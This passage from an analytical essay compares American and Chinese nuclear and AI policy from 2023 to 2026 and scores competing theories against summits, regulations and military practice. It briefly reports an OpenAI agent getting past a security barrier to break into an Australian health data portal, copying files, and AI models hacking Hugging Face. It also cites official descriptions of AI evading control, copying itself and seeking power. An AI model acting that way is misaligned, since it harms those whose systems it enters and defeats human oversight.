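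Many of these silos may be empty. The Pentagon thinks China has loaded more than 100 of them. A press release from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI, 2026) put the number at "hundreds", although Kristensen and Korda's chapter in the institute's own yearbook repeats the Pentagon's figure. In *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026*, Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2026) saw no widespread loading in commercial satellite images, though they may have missed it. They can match the Pentagon's warhead total only by assigning up to 160 warheads to the new silos. They also recall that in 1984 American military intelligence expected China to have more than 800 warheads by 1994. In 2020 the Pentagon still put the stockpile in the low 200s.

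China is probably also preparing to launch under attack, which its armed forces call an "early warning counterstrike". The U.S. Department of Defense says Chinese satellites can reportedly detect a missile within 90 seconds of launch, and a command centre receives the alert within three to four minutes. In December 2024 China fired several intercontinental missiles in quick succession from a training centre, as it would have to if warheads were on their way. Kristensen and colleagues caution that China may want only the ability to disperse or launch quickly in a crisis, without a settled policy of firing on warning. Launching under attack is compatible with a promise not to use nuclear weapons first, as long as the warning is real.

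Much else has stayed the same. A Chinese government white paper repeated the no-first-use policy in November 2025. China is thought to keep nearly all its warheads apart from their missiles, though Kristensen and Korda estimate that up to 34 may be with operational forces. China is also far from parity with the United States and Russia. Breaking Defense's *China military buildup leaves US increasingly vulnerable* (2025) gives totals of about 3,700 American warheads and 4,300 Russian ones. The Pentagon's highest recent projection was 1,500 Chinese warheads by 2035, less than half the American total, and its latest reports have left that projection out.

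Zhang argues that China is expanding its nuclear force because it is applying its old standard to a new main adversary. This explanation is simpler than that of some American officials, who think China is seeking parity or preparing to use nuclear threats against its neighbours. In the 1980s China stopped building once it could retaliate against Soviet cities. It could hardly reach the United States, but the two were then close to being allies. After 2011 Beijing came to see Washington as its main adversary and feared that accurate American weapons and missile defences would leave it unable to retaliate. Chinese leaders set the scale of the new force during the military reforms of 2015–16.

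If Zhang is right, both theories explain part of the record. Strategic culture explains the inherited standard of sufficient retaliation, while American weapons determine how many missiles China needs to meet it. But Waltz's theory also allows for a small, secure force, so stopping at 1,000 or 1,500 warheads would not show which theory is better. Abandoning no first use would be stronger evidence against the cultural account, and so would planning for limited nuclear war. The Pentagon has published little evidence of such planning, but it believes that China is probably seeking warheads of less than 10 kilotons for limited counterstrikes, the kind of option that Schlesinger wanted and the Soviet General Staff later studied.

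The structural theory does not easily explain why China waited so long to build its new silos, since American missiles had threatened its small force for decades. Poverty and good relations with Washington could explain much of the wait, but so could the beliefs of Mao and Zhou. An analyst who in 2010 considered the small force a permanent Chinese trait would have been badly wrong within about ten years, and China's declared policy would not have revealed the mistake.

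### What each theory predicts for AI

Chinese restraint in AI could also be temporary. Rendall and colleagues find that China does not obviously talk or behave, at least in public, as if it were racing to superintelligence. They quote Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who thinks people associated with the United States have constructed and promoted almost all of the story of such a race, with much of the lobbying coming from the technology industry. A cultural theorist could see Chinese restraint as a national habit, and a structural theorist could see it as a sign that Beijing does not yet feel threatened. An analyst of domestic politics would look first at who in Washington profits from the story. Telling these explanations apart requires specific predictions made before the evidence comes in.

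The cultural predictions in the table are based on traits older than modern AI, to avoid the circular reasoning that Johnston criticised. The American traits are confidence in technical superiority and reluctance to put private business under central control. The Chinese traits are tight party control and a willingness to have less than a rival as long as the country feels secure.

| Policy | Strategic culture | Structural convergence | Learning | Domestic interests |
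|---|---|---|---|---|
| Declared policy | Washington stresses leadership, Beijing control and self-defence, whoever is ahead | The side that is behind asks for limits and the leader resists them | One side adopts the other's account of a danger after contact | Changes when different firms or agencies gain influence |
| Rules for developers | Beijing supervises closely and Washington leaves firms freer, even after a serious accident | Both drop rules that slow their best developers and guard their secrets more closely | Similar tests and reporting rules follow a shared method or a known failure | Large firms get rules that suit them |
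| Military use | China keeps decisions at the top and the United States delegates more | Both automate similar tasks once their technology is similar | Both restrict a use after an accident or exercise exposes its danger | Contractors sell systems that commanders did not request |
| Willingness to slow down | China accepts second place if it feels secure, but the United States does not | Neither slows alone; both may accept limits they can check | Follows evidence that officials on both sides believe | Only where powerful firms lose little |
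| Evidence against it | The two governments swap positions when the lead changes hands | One slows its best developers for years while a close rival continues | A well-understood disaster changes nothing, or policy changes before the supposed lesson | Costly rules survive united opposition from the leading firms and agencies |

Convergence does not necessarily make anyone safer. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang fear that officials might tolerate a double-digit percentage risk of losing control of AI if the alternative were falling behind. Two governments that reasoned this way would have very similar policies, as the structural theory predicts, but both would be accepting that risk.

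Learning could have the opposite effect, but only if failures are serious enough to notice and small enough to survive. Prussia's neighbours had time to copy its general staff after watching others lose wars. A government that lost control of a superintelligent system might not get another chance, so governments would have to learn from the failures of weaker systems.

The table will work best for loss of control. Most of the theories allow for cooperation against misuse by terrorists or criminals, so an agreement on misuse would reveal little about which theory is right. The timing of a policy change should be better evidence. A government that relaxes its safety rules soon after a rival releases a better model is probably responding to competition. If it tightens them after its own system fails, it has probably learned from the failure. If it changes them after a new group of companies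 gains access to the president or the Politburo, domestic interests are the likelier cause.

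## American and Chinese approaches to AI risk, 2023 to 2026

In public, the American government mostly talks about winning a race in AI, while the Chinese government talks about keeping the technology under control. American analysts once drew a similar contrast between McNamara's speeches and Soviet military textbooks, and it misled them. Analysts of AI also need to distinguish official statements from the rules governments enforce, what developers do before releasing a model, and how armed forces use the technology. The contrast between the two countries varies across these areas, and it partly reverses on the risk of losing control of AI.

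### Official statements

Both governments want to lead in AI. In 2017 China's State Council published a plan to make the country the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. *America's AI Action Plan*, which the Trump administration published in 2025, describes a race for global dominance. The Chinese plan counts against the view that China will be content with second place in AI, as it long was with nuclear weapons.

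Chinese leaders combine this ambition with a stock phrase about control. In October 2023 Xi Jinping announced a Global AI Governance Initiative that calls for ensuring that AI always remains under human control. He said much the same at the White House on 24 September 2026. Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, noticed that Xi was echoing what speakers had said at the UN Security Council the day before. But the phrase was nearly three years old by then, so he was probably repeating a standard phrase in Chinese diplomacy.

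American statements have changed much more. In October 2023 President Biden ordered developers of the most powerful models to report their safety tests to the government. Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office in January 2025. In September 2026 he told the UN General Assembly that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI, and two days later he wrote online, "Our guardrail is the DOJ!", meaning the Department of Justice. His Action Plan is less dismissive and recommends research into how models work and how to control them, as well as government testing of the most capable models for national security risks.

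A change in who had influence explains the reversal better than American strategic culture or the balance with China. Under both presidents, the culture was the same and the United States was ahead in AI. But technology investors who disliked Biden's order had backed Trump, and one of them, David Sacks, became his adviser on AI.

Both governments have described the risk of losing control of AI in official documents. Biden's order covered models that could evade human control through deception. In September 2024 a Chinese standards committee published an *AI Safety Governance Framework*, which lists the risk that AI might acquire resources, copy itself, seek power and try to seize control from humans. Six months earlier, Chinese and Western scientists meeting in Beijing had proposed red lines against AI that copies itself or seeks power. The scientists may have influenced the committee, as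 American physicists may have influenced Soviet views on missile defence in the 1960s. But nobody has published an account of how the committee drafted the passage, and Chinese officials were already calling for "controllable" AI in 2019.

### What the two presidents agreed

CCTV News' *世界周刊丨中美AI “拐点”？* (2026), a Chinese state television report on whether US-China relations over AI had reached a turning point, gives the official chronology. Biden and Xi agreed to start a dialogue on AI between their governments when they met near San Francisco in November 2023, and officials held the first session in Geneva on 14 May 2024. In Lima that November, the two presidents affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons and promised to develop military AI prudently.

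The Lima statement is the clearest case of one government adopting the other's position. The United States had already committed in 2022 to keeping a human "in the loop" for nuclear decisions, and China joined it after a year of contact. Beijing gave up little by agreeing, since nothing suggests it wanted a computer to decide on a nuclear war. An opinion article in Breaking Defense (2025) pointed out a year later that the two governments still had to work out how to implement and verify the commitment.

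Trump met Xi three times between May and November 2026. The May talks in Beijing covered AI, but the two governments signed nothing, according to Stan's *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two* (2026). The September visit to Washington was more productive. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) lists an AI dialogue, with the next exchange in November, and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The two armed forces also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communication (Xinhua, *Chinese, U.S. militaries agree to strengthen crisis communication, prevention*, 2026), which would cover military crises in general.

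ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the American and Chinese announcements, which match almost word for word except for the name of the technology. The White House announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", using the term Trump prefers to "artificial intelligence", while Beijing announced an "AI Dialogue". According to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, the White House said the two leaders had agreed to use the new term, but Beijing's announcement did not use it. The difference matters only for determining which systems the channel covers, since researchers do not call any present AI superintelligent.

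The third meeting took place in Shenzhen on 19 November. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that the presidents agreed to establish "minimum guardrails" and discussed superintelligence without explaining what it meant. Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026) instead quotes Trump as referring to "joint guardrails" and notes that he gave no details. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reports that Trump also warned in Shenzhen that regulation could hamper innovation.

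In Xinhua's Chinese-language account of the meeting, Xi calls for closer communication and coordination to prevent AI safety risks, and the formula about human control follows. Trump mentions superintelligence only as an area for cooperation, after energy and before a promise to handle each side's concerns fairly. The account does not mention military decisions.

The next day Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary, told CNBC that the presidents had agreed on those too. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report, quotes two versions of the agreement. In one, humans must be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes. In the other, a human must be involved in launching a "major military operation". The first would cover a drone choosing its target, but the second might not. Voice of America found no mention of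 the agreement in the written statements released after the talks, and Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, reports that neither side has explained how it would work.

These contacts partly fit the structural prediction that the side that is behind asks for limits and the leader resists them. Xi called for coordination and, according to Roytburg, also wanted looser American controls on advanced chips. Washington tightened the controls three days before the Shenzhen meeting, and Bessent said that American laboratories had to keep their lead. But Bessent had also proposed in September that the two governments notify each other of AI incidents that affect national security. Under Biden, too, the United States did much of the asking, even though it led in the technology.

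The American and Chinese governments had agreed on the incident channel in principle by the end of May 2026, according to Kevin Rudd, a former Australian prime minister quoted by CCTV News. In June an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government health data portal after a security barrier had stopped it, copied internal files and tried to write to the server. OpenAI apologised on 28 September, three days after Xi's visit ended. American commentators compared the new channel to the hotline that followed the Cuban missile crisis. The summer's incidents may have hurried the agreement along, but by Rudd's account they did not prompt it.

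### Rules for developers

China regulates AI services before they reach the public. Under interim measures in force since August 2023, a company offering a generative AI service that could influence public opinion or mobilise people must pass a security assessment and file its algorithm with the authorities. Under a technical standard from February 2024, the company needs at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 kinds of risk, and at least 90 percent of a sample of the answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95 percent of the questions it should refuse and no more than 5 percent of the questions it should answer. Since September 2025, China has also required visible labels on AI-generated content and hidden labels in the file's metadata.

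The standard lists political risks first, beginning with content that violates "core socialist values". The interim measures also exempt models that a company does not offer to the public in mainland China. A Chinese laboratory could therefore build a model able to escape its control and test it internally without filing anything under these rules. The *AI Safety Governance Framework* covers that danger, but it is voluntary guidance.

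American state laws focus on disasters and leave most content unregulated. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers of the most advanced models to publish their safety frameworks, protect whistleblowers and report critical safety incidents within 15 days. The law covers models that evade their developer's control, including during internal use. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), the act applies to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, gives them 72 hours to report an incident and allows fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. Illinois will require annual independent audits from 2028.

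The usual contrast between a strict China and a permissive America therefore holds for speech and market access, but California's binding rules on loss of control are stricter than China's. They are still not very strict, since a developer can comply by publishing a plan and reporting when something goes wrong, and a $1 million fine is small for a company with $500 million in revenue.

In December 2025 Trump ordered the Department of Justice to challenge state AI laws in court. He has not replaced them with similar federal requirements, and the incidents of summer 2026 did not change his public position. State legislators were willing to supervise AI companies, which makes it harder to attribute the federal position to a general American reluctance to supervise private business, as a cultural theorist would.

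Neither country has dropped its rules to help its developers win the race, although the structural theory predicted that both would. China has added requirements since 2023, and American states have written the first laws on catastrophic risk. Some details do suggest pressure to loosen the rules. A draft that China's regulators published in April 2023 would have required all training data to be accurate, but under the final version companies need only take effective measures to improve accuracy. The regulators had registered 346 generative AI services by the end of March 2025, so getting permission cannot have been very hard. In California, the governor vetoed a tougher bill in 2024 after much of the industry had campaigned against it.

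### What developers do before a release

American companies published the first AI risk frameworks, in which a developer names dangerous abilities and explains how it will test for them and what it will do if a model has them. Anthropic and OpenAI published theirs in 2023, and Google DeepMind followed in 2024. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies, including China's Zhipu, promised to write such frameworks. Seventeen Chinese companies signed a looser set of safety commitments that December. In July 2025 the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy, published a framework with "yellow lines" for early warning and "red lines" that no model should cross.

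This is fairly good evidence of learning. The method came from identifiable companies, developers from both countries discussed it at a summit, and a Chinese laboratory then produced its own version. Adoption was voluntary, however, and China's leading companies have been slower than American ones to publish frameworks.

Companies can also weaken their frameworks. Anthropic's original policy committed it to pause if its models became more dangerous than its safety measures could handle, but in February 2026 it dropped the commitment to pause unilaterally. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told Time that such a promise made little sense while competitors were moving ahead. In November the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, cited the decision when it organised a public statement calling Anthropic unsafe.

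Kaplan's explanation is what a theory of competitive pressure would predict, but the pressure came largely from inside the United States. OpenAI and Google are closer competitors to Anthropic than any Chinese developer is, and Anthropic would probably have faced much the same choice if China had no AI industry. The structural theory explains rivalry between states, so competition among American companies is at most partial evidence for it.

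Other decisions are harder to explain as moves in a race. In October 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro after removing material about cyberattacks from the model's training data. The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026) reports that this lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5 to 81 percent, while its predecessor had scored 33 percent. Moonshot gave up about a sixth of the possible improvement, which limited the added danger, but the released model was still much better at hacking than the old one.

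Anthropic handled the same problem differently. In April 2026 it gave only selected organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model with unusual hacking ability, so that they could secure their software. In June it released a model of the same class to the public, with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model.

The companies' products are enough to explain the difference between these approaches, without attributing it to one company being American and the other Chinese. Anthropic runs its models on computers it controls, so it can choose its customers and block requests. Moonshot publishes its *weights*, the numbers that make up a trained model, and cannot restrict anyone who has downloaded them. It has to remove a dangerous ability before release or accept that users will have it.

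Safeguards can also hinder defenders. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models. Clément Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, told the Security Council that safeguards had made closed American models refuse to help his team respond, so the team used an open Chinese model instead.

Outside testing is further developed in the United States. In October 2026 Anthropic gave six employees of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, access similar to that of its own staff. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions. OpenAI announced arrangements with four outside assessors the following month. In China the most important outside tests are those required by regulators, and they focus on content. An American company can end its arrangement with METR more easily than a Chinese company can avoid the regulators' tests.

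Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told the Security Council that his company had slowed its own AI development before and would do so again. If that is accurate, competitive pressure does not always prevent a leading developer from slowing down. But he was asking governments to trust his industry at the time, and outsiders cannot easily tell a deliberate delay from an ordinary one.

### Military doctrine and practice

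A Pentagon directive revised in January 2023 sets American policy on autonomous weapons. Commanders and operators must be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but no one has to approve each target. The directive allows new autonomous weapons if senior officials have reviewed them.

In 2022, at the UN talks in Geneva, China proposed a ban on "unacceptable" autonomous weapons, which it defined very narrowly. An unacceptable weapon would be lethal, operate without human control throughout its task, be impossible to switch off, kill indiscriminately, and be able to learn beyond human expectations. Few armed forces would want such a weapon. China could support the ban and still build weapons that choose their own targets, as long as somebody could stop them.

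American and Chinese experts have not agreed on what key AI terms mean. Brookings' *glossary of artificial intelligence terms* came out of an unofficial US-China dialogue that the institute has run with Tsinghua University since 2019. The participants decided to write two parallel glossaries so that each side could see what the other meant. Modern Diplomacy's *Preventing Blind Trust* (2025) reports that there was still no common glossary by October 2025. The Chinese experts had begun to define "meaningful human control", but the Americans did not use the term. Bessent says that both presidents want humans involved, but the two sides have no shared definition of involvement.

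Experts continue to work on the risks of military AI, but the American and Chinese governments have been less forthcoming. In Brookings' *Advancing human control of military AI*, published in September 2026, an American and a Chinese author each suggested steps the two countries could take on acceptable military uses. In February 2026, about a third of the countries at an international conference on military AI in Spain signed a declaration on its use, but the United States and China did not.

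In practice both armed forces want AI in their command systems. Early in 2026 the American defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, signed a strategy for an "AI-first" force. Fujimoto and Benz describe an older Pentagon project that uses AI to sort incoming information and speed up commanders' decisions. One of the project's five lines of effort is to connect its network to nuclear command and communications, though that does not mean letting AI decide on a launch.

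Stokes (2024) told a congressional advisory commission that Beijing expects AI to be central to its military power. *Harnessed Lightning*, a 2021 study from Georgetown University, provides better evidence because it looked at what the Chinese armed forces bought. Many of the 343 AI equipment contracts it examined from 2020 were for intelligence analysis, predicting when equipment would need maintenance, and uncrewed vehicles. The Pentagon buys AI for the same jobs. The contracts do not show how much Chinese commanders trust the equipment or who has to approve its recommendations, so the cultural prediction that China will keep decisions at the top remains untested.

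An article published by China-US Focus, a Hong Kong-based website, warns that fighting at the speed of AI could outpace human commanders or "seduce" them into escalation. The American navy may have come close to an accident of this kind. According to CCTV News, CNN reported in September 2026 that an intelligence analyst's chatbot had misidentified an ordinary merchant ship's cargo as nuclear material. American forces were preparing to board the ship when an officer looked at the report again and found that AI had helped write it. The case suggests that agreements requiring only that a human be involved may not be enough, because at least one person was involved when the mistake entered the report and a second person had to catch it.

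The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic over limits on military AI is the best documented in either country. Anthropic wanted assurances that the Pentagon would not use the company's model, Claude, for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions and designated the company a supply-chain risk. A federal appeals court upheld the designation 2–1 on 25 September 2026. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer explains in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) that the majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. A month before the appeals ruling, a federal court in California had found that a parallel designation was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech.

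This fits badly with the idea that Washington is reluctant to put private business under central control. The government treated a contractor that set conditions much as one would expect Beijing to. The difference between the two political systems appeared afterwards, when Anthropic sued, won one case and publicly appealed the other. A Chinese company would probably not do this, so a lack of similar disputes in China may mean only that companies there do not dare to start them.

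In this dispute, the customer wanted more than the supplier was willing to sell. That also makes it an exception to the pattern that Hines's witnesses described in the Soviet Union, where factories pressed weapons on officers who had not asked for them.

### Culture, regime or competition

Scholars who emphasise national differences usually explain them by political system more than by culture. In *Digital Empires* (2023), the law professor Anu Bradford contrasts America's market-driven model with China's state-driven one. *China's AI Regulations and How They Get Made* (2023), by Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, traces China's rules to party ideology, public controversies, the work of academics and journalists, and competition among ministries. The party controlled the media long before generative AI, and that control explains the content rules without any appeal to ancient attitudes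 to technology or war.

The legal scholar Angela Huyue Zhang argues in *The Promise and Perils of China's Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) that the rules are also less strict than they look. The Chinese state invests in AI companies, buys their products and wants them to succeed, so, in her view, it regulates them leniently. If she is right, China's published rules make its approach look more different from America's than it is. China's enforcement record would be a better guide, but it is harder for outsiders to see.

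Rendall and colleagues emphasise competition and worry that American policy might provoke a full race. Because neither government can measure the other's AI well, each might fear that the other was about to gain a decisive advantage, for instance by finding its submarines or building a working missile defence. The weaker side might then automate its nuclear decisions, with the Soviet Dead Hand as a precedent. This would be a form of convergence on dangerous behaviour. In the Lima statement, China and the United States committed, at least in words, not to automate these decisions.

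Countries can compete for reasons other than security. Hatz cites a study by Barnhart, who used the space race to argue that prestige can drive technological rivalry. Hatz also reports that scholars generally do not regard AI competition as a whole as an arms race, because most uses of AI are civilian.

Some researchers think people exaggerate the disagreement. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues argued in *Overcoming Barriers to Cross-cultural Cooperation in AI Ethics and Governance* (2020) that misunderstanding between East Asia and the West was often a bigger obstacle than fundamental differences in values. The Chinese and American official texts on loss of control are consistent with this view, because they describe similar dangers in similar language.

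Surveys show that Chinese people are more optimistic about AI than Americans, but this difference does not explain the two countries' rules. In a 2024 Ipsos poll of 23,685 adults in 32 countries, 83 percent of Chinese respondents thought that AI products and services had more benefits than drawbacks, compared with 39 percent of American respondents. The Chinese respondents were more urban and better educated than the country as a whole, which may account for some of the gap. China nevertheless has the stricter checks on new services. Those checks may be part of the reason Chinese people are optimistic, but public fear of AI can hardly have been the reason for introducing them.

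Expert opinion is less well documented. In 2016 Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 352 machine-learning researchers and compared them by where they had taken their first degrees. The Asian group expected AI to outperform people at every task in about 30 years, and the North American group in about 74. By Grace's 2023 survey of 2,778 respondents, the expected dates for such AI had become much earlier, so the gap may no longer exist. Nobody seems to have asked officials in Washington and Beijing the same questions. Soviet officials only began to speak openly in 1990, so even a good survey of serving officials might not reveal much.

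### Scoring the predictions

The table below scores the 16 predictions about AI. "Supported" means events up to early December 2026 fit the prediction better than they fit its opposite. Two theories can both be right about the same policy, so support for one does not rule out other explanations.

| Policy | Strategic culture | Structural convergence | Learning | Domestic interests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
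| Declared policy | Undecided: the contrast exists, but the lead has not changed hands | Undecided: Xi asks for coordination, but Washington proposed the incident notices | Supported: China joined the American position on nuclear decisions | Supported: American policy reversed with a new president and new advisers |
| Rules for developers | Supported: Beijing approves services in advance and Washington does not | Contradicted: both countries have added rules, and Chinese firms publish weights | Supported: a Chinese laboratory adapted the risk framework | Supported: tougher drafts failed or became milder |
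| Military use | Undecided: China's practice is secret | Supported: both buy AI for similar tasks | Undecided: no known accident has led to a shared restriction | Undecided: Anthropic wanted to sell less than the Pentagon asked for |
| Willingness to slow down | Undecided: China has not said it would accept second place | Supported: neither government has slowed its developers alone | Undecided: incidents led to talks but no slowdown | Undecided: there has been no slowdown to examine |

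Some of these scores could easily change. Beijing's close supervision counts in favor of strategic culture because that theory predicted it, but the party's need to control information explains it just as well. The structural theory's prediction about rules failed partly because the new rules burdened developers so little. The failure would be much more serious if China or California adopted a rule that delayed its best developers for a year, then kept the rule while a rival caught up. The structural theory's prediction about secrecy may still come true. Alibaba launched its most advanced model, Qwen4-Max, in November 2026 without publishing the weights.

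The strongest evidence for the structural theory is that neither government has slowed AI development unilaterally. This was also the theory's easiest prediction to meet, because it required no action. A government that did not believe in the danger, or that listened only to its technology companies, would have behaved the same way.

Half the scores are "undecided", mostly because the period is short and much of the evidence is declared policy. An analyst relying on Soviet public statements in the late 1970s would have concluded that Soviet leaders had no interest in limited nuclear war, while the General Staff was working through scenarios for one. The best evidence about China also comes from public sources, namely speeches, published rules and summit announcements, and no Chinese equivalent of Danilevich has described what officials say in private. Even in the United States, Trump's public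 rejection of international controls was a poor guide to what his Treasury Secretary was proposing to China that week.

Trump and Xi expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December 2026. A written definition of an AI incident, or of a major military operation, would be better evidence than another statement about human control, because each side could check whether the other was keeping to it.
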